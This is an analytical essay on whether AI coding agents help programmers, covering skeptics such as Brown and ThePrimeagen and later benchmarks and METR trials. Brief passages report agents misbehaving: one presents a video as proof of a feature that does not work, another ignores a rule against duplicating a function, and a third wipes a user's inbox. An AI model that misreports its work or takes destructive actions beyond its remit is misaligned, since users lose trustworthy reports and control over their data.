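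Brown's own use of AI fits his formula. He called vibe coding mostly a bad idea and said he was not a fan of it for anything that has to run more than once. But he had found one use that saved him a lot of time, the "spike", a quick experiment that a programmer writes to find out how something works and then throws away. He would keep prompting the model, ignoring its code, until the prototype did what he wanted. Then he took the code apart, rebuilt the useful pieces by hand in his real project, and deleted the rest. Discarded code leaves no debt, so there is almost nothing to subtract from the speed he gained.

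### Seventy years to AGI

On March 10, 2025, Brown told his readers that AGI might be decades away, citing *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). By his summary, reaching AGI with current techniques would take 70 years, or graphics processors worth 40 million times Apple's market value. He admitted that the study "does validate my existing biases" and that he therefore couldn't be completely impartial. But he thought it had the data and mathematical rigor that predictions of imminent AGI lacked.

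The researchers, at Tsinghua and Renmin universities in China, measure intelligence by the number of wrong attempts before a right one. They found that the probability of x failures is roughly proportional to 1/x^α, so long runs of failure are rarer when α is larger. If α is 2, a run ten times longer is a hundred times less likely, and if α is 3, it is a thousand times less likely. When α is 2 or less, very long runs are common enough that the average number of failures is infinite. Between 2 and 3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so a few cases can be disastrously worse than the rest. Above 3, both are finite, and the researchers call this the Autonomous Level because, in their view, such a system can reliably find solutions without supervision.

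For language models, they gave the model a text up to some point and looked at its ranking of possible next words, rather than counting real attempts at a task. If the word the human author had written came fortieth, they recorded 39 failures. They did this with models from the Qwen2.5 family, which range from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Then they plotted α against model size on logarithmic scales, drew a straight line through the points and extended it until α reached 3.

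The line reached 3 at about 10^18 parameters for mathematics, law and coding, and at about 10^26 for general English text from the web. The 70-year estimate assumes that the largest trainable model in 2025 had a trillion (10^12) parameters and that this limit doubles every 18 months, so reaching 10^26 would take about 46.5 doublings. The same method gives 30 years for coding, which Brown did not mention, although coding is his subject.

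The arithmetic is right, but the method has serious problems. The largest model the researchers tested was 144 times the size of the smallest, but the model they forecast is more than a quadrillion times the size of the largest. Over that distance, a small error in the slope causes a large error in the forecast. If α rose 50% faster with size beyond the largest tested model, the 70 years would shrink to about 45. The researchers acknowledge that in some tasks their points bend downward for the biggest models, which would make the wait longer, and they call the straight line optimistic. They also report that newer models tend to do better than older ones, which would make the wait shorter.

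A deeper problem is that if an author wrote "begin" and the model ranked "start" higher, this counted as a failure even though the model's sentence was perfectly good. To estimate how well a model solves the task, rather than how well it matches one particular text, Zhan and colleagues assume that the number of attempts needed to find any correct answer is proportional to the number needed to find the human author's answer. They say they have not verified this. People can't reliably guess the next word of a stranger's web page either, and the researchers acknowledge that humans may fall short of the Autonomous Level on some tasks.

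The score also leaves out how often a model is right the first time. The researchers fitted the forecast's α only to cases with 10 to 100 failures. A model that chose the correct word first 99% of the time could still be at the lowest level if its rare mistakes were bad enough. That makes some sense for a driverless car, but it produces strange results elsewhere. By this measure, the models could hardly do basic addition and subtraction but were much better at competition mathematics. This is probably because the elementary problems required a bare number as the answer, while the competition problems came with long written solutions to predict. Chatbots of the time routinely solved the elementary problems when they wrote out the steps.

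The paper contains evidence that models can improve in ways other than getting bigger. On the simple task of recognizing handwritten digits, three program designs performed at different levels, and the researchers credit the design that took account of how images work. They also mention DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 whose developers had used trial-and-error training to improve its mathematics and code. This was the best argument against the 70-year figure when Brown wrote, because companies had already begun to improve models without making them bigger, and a forecast based on size alone left that out.

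The comparison Brown enjoyed most, that the model would need 100,000 times as many parameters as all of humanity has neurons, is also poor. Parameters correspond more closely to the connections between neurons, and each neuron has thousands of them. Counting connections instead would cut the ratio to 100 or less.

His conclusion would follow if AGI required the Autonomous Level at predicting web text, if size were the only way to get there, and if chips kept improving at the old pace. The first assumption has little support, and the second was already doubtful. He had dismissed Altman's ranking because nobody had shown that it correlated with useful work, but nobody had shown that for α either. He had read Cognition's code line by line and could have noticed this too, but he liked the answer, as he more or less said himself.

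### What 76% of researchers doubted

A week later Brown quoted the AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling means using more computing power, more data and larger models.

The figure comes from an opinion poll. Francesca Rossi, the association's president, assembled 24 experienced researchers to write chapters on 17 topics between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. They sent a questionnaire to the association's community, and 475 people replied. According to AAAI, 67% of them worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. About 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% may describe fewer than 475 people. Even 150 answers would give a margin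 of error of about 7 points, so random error isn't a concern, but the people who answered may differ from those who ignored the survey. Academics, who mostly cannot afford to train the largest models, may also see less of what that training achieves.

The wording of the question matters more than the sample, and journalists reported it differently. TechSpot described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, while The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, referred to language models in general. A researcher who thought that bigger models would never be enough without some new training method, but would be enough with one, might have answered "very unlikely" to the first version and "likely" to the second.

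The question also didn't specify a date, so someone could doubt scaling and still expect AGI within five years by another route. About 62% of respondents estimated that human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs follow explicit rules of logic. This suggests they thought current AI was missing symbolic methods, which researchers can add. The chapter on robots even says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines with human-level performance or beyond.

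The survey is good evidence against the claim that AGI needs only more scale. Companies had often made that claim, so the correction is useful. But the survey is weak evidence that AGI is far off, because researchers' expectations have been wrong before. According to the AAAI chapter on ethics and safety, most researchers five years earlier would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system's behavior with plain English instructions, which companies now do every day. Most respondents also weren't trying to build AGI. Van der Weij reports in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

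### The cryptocurrency comparison

Brown's last argument is about the people making the predictions. In March 2025 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, published "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." Brown made a table comparing passages from it with passages from Roose's 2022 guide to cryptocurrency. In both, Roose contrasts San Francisco, where everyone discusses the subject, with places where people have barely heard of it, presents himself as a journalist won over by the evidence, and promises that the technology will transform society. Brown concluded that AI's promoters were making the same pitch as cryptocurrency's promoters, and were often the same people.

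The resemblance is real, and a reader who had only Roose's judgement to go on would be right to trust it less. But the table can't show that Roose was wrong about AI. A columnist who believed that readers were missing something important would write this way whether or not he was right, and someone could have written much the same about the internet in 1994. According to its subtitle, the article offered three arguments for taking progress towards AGI more seriously, but Brown compared the phrasing and did not answer the arguments.

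He also uses history to question fears about AI. When headlines in February 2025 said that AI was making its users dumber, he recalled that his grandmother had said the same about television and that Socrates had worried about writing. He was defending AI against a scare, so he isn't simply hostile to it. But this argument has the same weakness as the table, because earlier false alarms don't show whether the current one is false. He seems to have noticed, since he went on to describe a danger he did take seriously, which is that people tend to cope badly when an automated system suddenly hands them a problem and leaves them little time to respond.

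Brown's own newsletter contained the best reply to the comparison with cryptocurrency. In February he wrote that language models could already replace some lower-level coding, and a month later he praised them for building prototypes. He reported no comparable use for cryptocurrency. A technology can attract the same promoters as a failed one and still be useful, and Brown's experience as a programmer was better evidence of language models' usefulness than his table was.

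## ThePrimeagen and whether agents help skilled programmers

Brown found that a language model saved him a lot of time on one kind of job, writing throwaway prototypes. ThePrimeagen has been looking for such a job in his own programming since GitHub Copilot was new. He has programmed for 20 years, and he judges AI mostly by whether it makes him better or faster.

### From Copilot to an agent of his own

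ThePrimeagen was enthusiastic about Copilot at first. Nat Friedman, then the head of GitHub, sent him early access after seeing a clip of him asking for it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2025, ThePrimeagen recalled being amazed when it correctly predicted an "if" statement, the part of a program that chooses between two paths. Then he noticed that he kept introducing bugs and couldn't work out why. He concluded that he was letting mistakes through because he thought less carefully about code he read than about code he wrote. He gave Copilot up in 2024. In the notes to freeCodeCamp's *AI is overrated*, from the same year, his interviewer agreed with him that AI was useful but over-hyped, and that developers needed to slow down and improve their basic skills.

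By March 2025 he was using AI a good deal, but for things other than programming. He had written a game and made a Claude model play it against one from OpenAI, and he had used AI to turn his viewers' chat messages into questions from an imaginary engineering manager. He said of programming, "I just don't find it very useful yet". He thought AI did well when the work was predictable, and he contrasted TypeScript, a very common language for websites, with Zig, a newer one with less documentation. Brown made the same point that spring about code with few good examples online.

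He had also tried Devin, and loved the idea of sending an agent off to fix the small bugs that nobody gets round to. It did best when he narrowed the task to something like adding one clickable icon, but failed again if he specified too much. He always ended up rewriting the result, and wished he had spent the time getting better at Tailwind, a tool for styling web pages. He blamed some of his trouble with AI on his own lack of skill, and was thinking of spending two weeks doing everything in Cursor. He did not rule out AI replacing programmers. He said that if progress continued, programming would stop being a necessary skill at some distant point, but he refused to guess when, a more cautious forecast than Brown's "NEVER" of the year before.

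Less than a year later he was building an agent himself. The agent, called 99, runs inside Neovim, the text editor he uses, and was public by January 2, 2026, when Walker (2026) recommended it in *ThePrimeagen 99*. In *The AI Agent That Neovim Deserves*, ThePrimeagen described it as a test of the ideal way of working for people without "skill issues", programmers' slang for incompetence. The tool limits the AI to certain areas of the code, and he told anyone with a more general request to use OpenCode. In May, on his weekly show The Standup, he said he had spent a couple of months experimenting with another agent of his own. In the same episode a speaker, apparently ThePrimeagen, said he still ended up fixing whatever any of the models produced and had "yet to be happy" with it.

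ThePrimeagen's habits changed more than his opinion did. He went from giving up autocompletion to designing agents, but he complained in both 2025 and 2026 of having to redo the output. The models have improved since May, so his opinion may have changed.

### Reading the code

He complained that Copilot had made him a reviewer, and that he was worse at reviewing code than at writing it. In the Fridman interview he extended this complaint to other people's time, describing how the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program that an enormous amount of other software depends on, was receiving a flood of security reports written by language models. A typical report flagged a command that copies text because the text might be too long for the space reserved for it, even though the line just above already stopped the program in that case. Such a report takes seconds to write but takes an expert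 much longer to refute. ThePrimeagen called this "denial of attention" and expected attackers to do it on purpose to wear maintainers down.

Browne's experience supports him. According to TwinMind's *AI code is here. We need to be responsible with it*, Devin once added code to Browne's site that recorded an event whenever a banner loaded. The code generated 6.6 million events in a week, and the analytics service billed him $733 but offered a refund. Browne also complained of developers who answer questions about their code by saying that Claude wrote it. TJ, one of ThePrimeagen's co-hosts, said on The Standup that after about a week without reviewing his code, he found some 500 copies of one small function in it, although he had written a rule banning it.

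Better models weaken this argument, but less than one might expect. In February 2026 Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In *Eight more months of agents* (2026), David Crawshaw, an experienced programmer who had built an early agent, also reported a large improvement over a year. According to a summary on DEV Community, AI wrote about 25% of his code in February 2025 and about 90% a year later. He said that all of it still needed careful reading, and that he now spent 95% of his time reading, up from half. A better model makes fewer mistakes per line, but people are also tempted to produce many more lines with it. If a team triples its output while the error rate halves, it has 50% more errors to find.

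A later example than curl is a real bug that Google's AI tool Big Sleep found in FFmpeg, a video program that volunteers maintain. The Standup was discussing it by November 2025, and the chapter list on Play Podcasts' *The Standup with ThePrimeagen* includes the time maintainers spend sorting such reports. Even though the bug was real, somebody still had to deal with it. ThePrimeagen's show also carries advertisements for Code Rabbit, which sells automated code review, so he has a small financial interest in people worrying about unreviewed code and in AI being part of the solution.

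### Beginners

ThePrimeagen was most heated about advice to the young. "My big gripe with AI has nothing to do with its capabilities," he told Fridman. He objected to people who tell beginners to stop programming, or never to acquire a hard skill, because AI will do everything. He argued that a beginner who follows that advice can never be better than the models. The advice might be a good bet if models were about to become vastly superior to people, but otherwise the beginner would be stuck whenever the code grew complicated and the model went back and forth between two bugs.

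As an argument about what to do under uncertainty, this holds up well. Its weak point is the claim that people who use AI will fail to learn, which ThePrimeagen and Browne support with their experience but no measurements. According to TwinMind, they worried in their long conversation about vibe coding that "AI coding natives" might never learn the fundamentals.

ThePrimeagen's own education, which he described to Fridman in detail, is a good test case. As a student he couldn't understand recursion, in which a function calls itself to solve a smaller version of the same problem. He bought a textbook and sat in the computer lab for eight or ten hours, convinced that he would never be a programmer. He suddenly understood when the class had to write a program that finds a path through a maze by trying each direction in turn and backing out of dead ends. An agent would have written that program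 for him in a moment, and he might never have had the insight. But the long struggle hadn't taught him recursion either. He said his earlier exercises were bad ones that a simple loop could have solved. A student today could ask a chatbot for a better exercise on the first evening.

How people use the tools may therefore matter more than whether they use them. ThePrimeagen lets his son ask ChatGPT for help building things in the game Roblox, and wants his children to learn to program even if they have to abandon the skill in 20 years.

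Fridman disagreed with ThePrimeagen about experienced programmers. He thought that anyone who wasn't practicing with AI was falling behind, since it takes time to learn what a model knows and where it goes wrong. ThePrimeagen asked whether he had really missed anything by waiting if the tools were going to change so much that today's tricks became useless. He compared current prompting to programming with punch cards. His point about tricks is fair, but it fits poorly with his advice to beginners, because tools that change that fast might also make some hard skills obsolete.

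As models improve, unskilled people can build more, so they lose less at first by not learning to program. But beginners also get fewer chances to discover that they don't understand their own programs. The case for learning to program for a living would fail only if models no longer needed any correction, which ThePrimeagen accepts may happen one day.

### Experience when code is cheap

His most optimistic argument came out of a crisis of confidence. According to the machine-written summary *AI Amplifies Experience*, he had once written as many as 15,000 lines of code in a week without help. When he saw Garry Tan claim 37,000 a day, about 17 times as fast, he wondered what his 20 years of experience had been worth.

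ThePrimeagen concluded that when code takes almost no effort to produce, choosing the right code becomes more valuable, because bad choices compound. He compared the growth to 2ⁿ, which doubles at every step. He came to this view after seeing an AI propose forking Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, to solve a trivial problem on a web page. Forking Chromium means copying it and maintaining the copy separately. Compiling its code into a working program takes six hours on a recent computer, so the fork would have slowed every change the team made. An experienced programmer would rule the idea out at once.

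Nobody has measured such doubling, and he probably meant it as a figure of speech. But programmers do build new code on top of old decisions, and each addition makes the old decision harder to reverse. He had told Fridman something similar in 2025, saying that when he writes a small function, he is often preparing for something he will need 2,000 lines later, as a chess player prepares a move, and that he lost that foresight when AI let him go faster.

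Other heavy users report the same thing. Willison (2026) quoted and agreed with a developer named Mario, who wrote that a team running many agents doesn't feel the effect of the agents' small errors until it is too late. When humans wrote the code, their slower pace limited the damage. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison said that using agents well takes "every inch of my 25 years of experience". He can run four at once on different problems, but is worn out by 11 a.m.

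But Willison also gave an example of experience that had lost its value. He said his special strength throughout his career had been building a working prototype faster than anyone else, and now anyone can do it. Experience covers several skills, and easily produced code makes judgement more valuable and speed less so. Experienced programmers also have an obvious reason to want to believe that experience matters more than ever.

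This argument depends more than the other two on how good the models' judgement becomes. If a model never proposed forking Chromium, the person who can veto the idea would be less valuable. Being able to write code quickly also makes some mistakes easier to undo, as the programmers who call code disposable have noticed, but it helps less with a badly chosen data format once thousands of customers have files in it.

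### Browne's reply

In his May 2026 reply, Browne agreed with most of ThePrimeagen's complaints about agents. According to YouTube Summaries, he added that a tool that merges an agent's code without human approval is harmful at any scale. But he thought experienced engineers could achieve more by using agents as power tools, and he blamed the failures on process, not the technology. He also said that the market for writing boilerplate, the repetitive code that every project needs, was shrinking, but that engineers who understand whole systems were still in demand.

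ThePrimeagen had said almost the same about demand in 2025, when he advised programmers to take on bigger projects and understand more of the system. The two disagree mainly about the net effect of agents on expert programmers. Browne's explanation has a weakness, since an enthusiast can blame any failure on bad process. It would be more convincing if he had described a process in advance and shown that teams following it do better.

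Other programmers report similar experiences. In *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, Avdi says he took up AI reluctantly, but calls it a "personal force-multiplier" that let him finish projects he had given up on. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu jokes that when an agent does something that would get a human fired on the spot, he responds by starting a thousand more, which suggests he finds agents useful. These are self-reports, though, and a 2025 trial by the research group METR found that experienced developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

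### Coding and engineering

In August 2026 Browne drew a distinction between coding and engineering that explains much of the disagreement. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had said that coding was solved and bugs were not, and the programming teacher Matt Pocock had mocked him. According to YouTube Summaries' *Coding Is Solved, Engineering Is Not* (2026), Browne thought both were right. If "coding" means turning a precise description into working code, agents can do it. Planning, checking and designing a system are engineering, which agents can't yet do on their own.

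He estimated that an agent makes a well-specified change correctly 99% of the time and fixes 95% of its mistakes when told about them. If so, only one change in 2,000 would stay broken. But these figures are one user's impressions, and they assume that the change was well specified and that someone notices the mistakes. The argument had begun over a message in Claude Code's desktop application that was cut off at every reasonable window size. A model had written the text without displaying it on a screen, and nobody had checked how it looked.

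Browne's remedy is to make software easy to run and test, so that agents can check their own work and people can check the agents. He no longer expects reviewers to find ordinary bugs by reading, because an agent could catch any bug visible in the code. He wants reviewers to look for bad design and pointless tests, and someone to run the program. This answers only part of ThePrimeagen's argument about review, since Browne admits that he has repeatedly had to tell an agent that the video it supplied as proof showed the feature not working.

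Pocock's objection is closer to ThePrimeagen's point about experience. Pocock said that agents produce a lot with no regard for the future of the code, and that he had seen no evidence of strategic thinking from them. Browne largely agreed, though he finds agents excellent consultants while a person works out the strategy.

The line between coding and engineering is moving, however. In 2025 both Fridman and ThePrimeagen considered debugging among the things AI did worst. By August 2026 Browne thought the leading models could fix most bugs given a proper report and a minimal way to test the result, and Cherny said models were already partly better than he was at debugging and designing systems. Programmers whose confidence depends on what agents can't do will have to keep checking whether those limits still hold.

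### What he has said about catastrophe

ThePrimeagen takes no position on whether AI could kill everyone, either in his conversation with Fridman or in *AI Amplifies Experience*. His discussion of AI with Fridman lasts about 40 minutes and covers job losses, copyright, fake bug reports and companies that might pay to have their products favored in training data. He doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. When he complains of people announcing that "the end is nigh", he means the end of programming as a career. In *AI Amplifies Experience*, he was also answering predictions about the end of coding. He streams for many hours a week and may have said more about extinction there.

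His show has covered smaller dangers. The description of a February 2026 episode offered a "reality check for anyone letting agents run loose on their machine". Three weeks later the hosts discussed people who give agents full control of their computers, and a head of AI safety who had accidentally wiped her inbox.

ThePrimeagen says he can write 1,000 lines of code on a plane without looking anything up, and expects nearly all of them to be right, so an agent has to be very good to save him time. The same agent may greatly help someone who can barely program, including someone who wants to break into other people's computers. Doubting that agents help experts doesn't commit anyone to a view on catastrophe, because the doubt depends on how skilled the expert already is.

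## How the doubts held up against measured progress

The skeptics made most of their claims about coding agents in 2024 and 2025, and AI companies have released several generations of models since then. A claim may have been right when Brown or ThePrimeagen made it and wrong by late 2026. Researchers have since built better tests, some of which meet objections that Brown raised.

### Freelance work

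Cognition's claim about Upwork was false, but it raised a reasonable question about how much freelance work an AI system can do by itself. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index to measure this. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers. The projects cover trades including programming, architecture and video production. The AI system receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

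This design addresses some of Brown's objections to SWE-Lancer. The projects come from many clients instead of one company, and people judge the results, so an animation that plays correctly but looks terrible fails, as it would with a customer.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, which scored 2.5%. Its makers had boasted about Upwork that spring. GPT-5 scored 1.7%. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented these results as a correction to the hype, and the correction was fair at the time.

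The best score then grew more than sixteenfold in about a year. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, against 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On November 9 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the improvement came from stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, which the Center for AI Safety provided to its July models. This makes no difference to customers, who buy the whole system. More importantly, Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten. The index also supplies a finished brief, so it doesn't test finding a client or learning what they want, which was Brown's main objection to SWE-Lancer. Someone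 who hired an agent in late 2026 would still need to write a good brief and recognize bad work.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

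METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR assembled more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. It paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and took the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it had to rely on estimates. It then ran each AI agent six times on every task and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified notation, the curve is

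P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour, which gives a β of about 0.56. The curve then gives the model a one in three chance at a task that takes a person 40 hours, and 99% reliability only on tasks of about 11 seconds. The 11-second figure is a rough extrapolation, because METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% reliability. But the curve's shallow slope explains how the same model can amaze one user and frustrate another. A 12-hour horizon suggests that the model can be left alone for a day, yet it would fail one in five tasks that take a person an hour, which few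 employers would accept from an employee.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be the time an agent can work without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

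In March 2025 the best model had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the earlier trend to guess that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. She also warned that the 12-hour estimate was noisy, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

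By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it needed harder tasks. On November 20 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with the earlier figures, since the horizon went from 50 minutes to 40 hours, between five and six doublings, in the roughly 19 months between the two models.

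An independent check gives some reason to trust the trend more than any single figure. METR had treated the human times as exact, although many of them came from one or two people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty in the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If the new tasks have the same problem, the "work week" could be anything from two days to more than two weeks of work. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers remains untested. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could change.

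These results count against the 2025 view that coding agents were about to stop improving, but they don't show that an agent can do a week of an employee's job. METR gives its agents tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and it compares the agents with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. Brown had complained in 2025 about this difference between neatly defined tasks and real ones, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is also about how realistic METR's tasks are.

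### Contests and colored grids

Brown had suggested that OpenAI's models climbed the programming rankings by looking up stored answers. In September 2025, OpenAI tested a system on the problems from the ICPC World Finals, the top university programming contest. The organizers write new problems for the finals, so the solutions cannot have been in the training data. The Decoder reported that the system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. Practice on old problems surely helped, but a system that only looked up answers would have scored badly.

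His other objection, that nobody had connected contest rank with business value, still held after the contest. One month after the perfect score, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, strong evidence that doing well in contests is different from doing paid work.

Brown had also endorsed ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark of colored-grid puzzles on which language models scored 0% in March 2025. In February 2026 Google reported a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a model that reasons at length before answering. The people the creators recruited to take the test averaged about 60%.

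The creators had meanwhile prepared a third version, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and their score depends on how few actions they take compared with people. The best models scored below 1% when it came out in March 2026. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels and had in effect reached human parity.

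Companies probably train their models on puzzles like these, as a defender of Brown's view could point out, but the scored puzzles are new, so the training would have to teach something general enough to carry over to them. Brown chose the test because he thought memory would not be enough to pass it, so he should accept the result, at least for this kind of reasoning. The result is not much evidence about other weaknesses, and the same Astra matched the professionals on only about a fifth of the freelance projects.

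### Repairing and rewriting software

When Cognition launched Devin, its 13.86% on SWE-bench was the highest score any system had achieved. OpenAI later had people select 500 of the benchmark's clearer problems for a version called SWE-bench Verified, and by November 2025 the best model solved about 81% of them. The two figures come from different sets of problems, but that alone is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

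In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. Brown had predicted that SWE-Lancer's problems would also end up in training data.

In March 2026, METR also found that maintainers of some of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, when they reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests, would have rejected about half of them. In an earlier METR experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from large open-source projects, but none of it was ready to merge. The usual problems were missing documentation, inadequate testing and untidy code. Brown made a very similar criticism of the Upwork recording, where Devin's code worked but was needlessly awkward to maintain.

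In October 2026 Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, one of the more demanding tests of agents, which grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Cognition had earlier advertised Devin as having done a job it had not done. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored highest on the benchmark with 49.1%, so even the best model's changes fell short of what a maintainer would accept slightly more than half the time.

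Some individual projects are more striking than the scores. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. As he described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he ported about 535,000 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. In 2025, ThePrimeagen had named Zig as a language that AI handled badly. Anthropic owns Bun and benefits from the story, but Bun's code is public, so other programmers can inspect the result. Willison (2026) also describes meeting someone at a medium-sized company that had just used coding agents to rewrite its iPhone and Android apps.

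Agents are particularly well suited to rewriting existing programs, because the old program shows almost everything the new one should do, and a team can run both and compare them. Maintaining the new program afterwards is harder, as Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, pointed out in November 2026. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted, he described agents that had turned curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. During those weeks, curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs, including a few security flaws. Stenberg asked whether the Rust copies, which had none of those fixes, would keep up.

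Agents have also become good at finding faults, which Brown had doubted in early 2025. In September 2026 Willison (2026) and a colleague audited Datasette, his tool for exploring and publishing data, with Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The models helped find "some very subtle bugs". The two programmers spent almost a week on the fixes, which improved Datasette. For most of the bugs, one programmer wrote a test that exposed the bug and the other wrote the fix, so two people looked at each one. Willison now includes security audits by models in all his development work.

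### Whether experts work faster

ThePrimeagen's doubt was about programmers like himself, and METR had already begun a randomized trial on such programmers when he talked to Fridman in March 2025. The trial, published that July, involved 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they had known for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and METR randomly assigned each to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

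Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

Random assignment matters here because programmers normally use AI for the jobs it does well, which makes it look better than it is. The developers were the kind of people whose testimony makes up much of the debate about AI tools, and they misjudged both the direction and the size of the effect. That weakens Browne's and Willison's enthusiasm as evidence, but it also weakens ThePrimeagen's disappointment, since people who misjudge their speed in one direction may also misjudge it in the other.

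METR's recordings support his explanation. The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and although they spent less time typing, they used part of the time saved to read and clean up what it wrote. They knew their projects so well that the AI could add little to what they knew. The result therefore doesn't show how AI would affect a beginner, or an expert in an unfamiliar project. With only 16 developers, the true slowdown could have been as small as 2% or as large as 39%.

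METR began a larger trial in August 2025. By February 2026, when METR (2026) included the new data in a progress report, the experiment was breaking down because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, which were probably those where AI helped most. Among developers who had been in the first trial, AI now cut the time by an estimated 18%, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. Among new recruits, the estimate was 4%, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include no effect. METR still thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, and its estimates were probably too low because of the missing tasks.

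Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and formerly head of AI at Tesla, changed his mind in the same months. In October 2025 he published nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, and said he had written nearly all of it by hand because agents were unhelpful. He also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would take about a decade to make agents work properly. In the February 2026 post that Willison (2026) quoted, he said that agents had started working the previous December and that the change had not been gradual "progress as usual". He credited the new models' quality, "long-term coherence and tenacity", and added that there were a number of qualifications.

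This is also one person's impression, and such impressions were far off in METR's trial. But Karpathy had tried the tools two months earlier and found them inadequate, so he wasn't a habitual enthusiast for agents. He was also describing whole tasks that the agent either finished or didn't, and people are more likely to misjudge whether a job took 80 minutes or 119 than whether it got done. METR's horizons and the Remote Labor Index both rose in the following months, as one would expect if he was right.

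Newer evidence compares models with one another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much AI adds in total. But if Opus 4.6 didn't slow people down, participants with Fable 5 worked at nearly twice the speed of someone without AI, on a task with a measurable goal.

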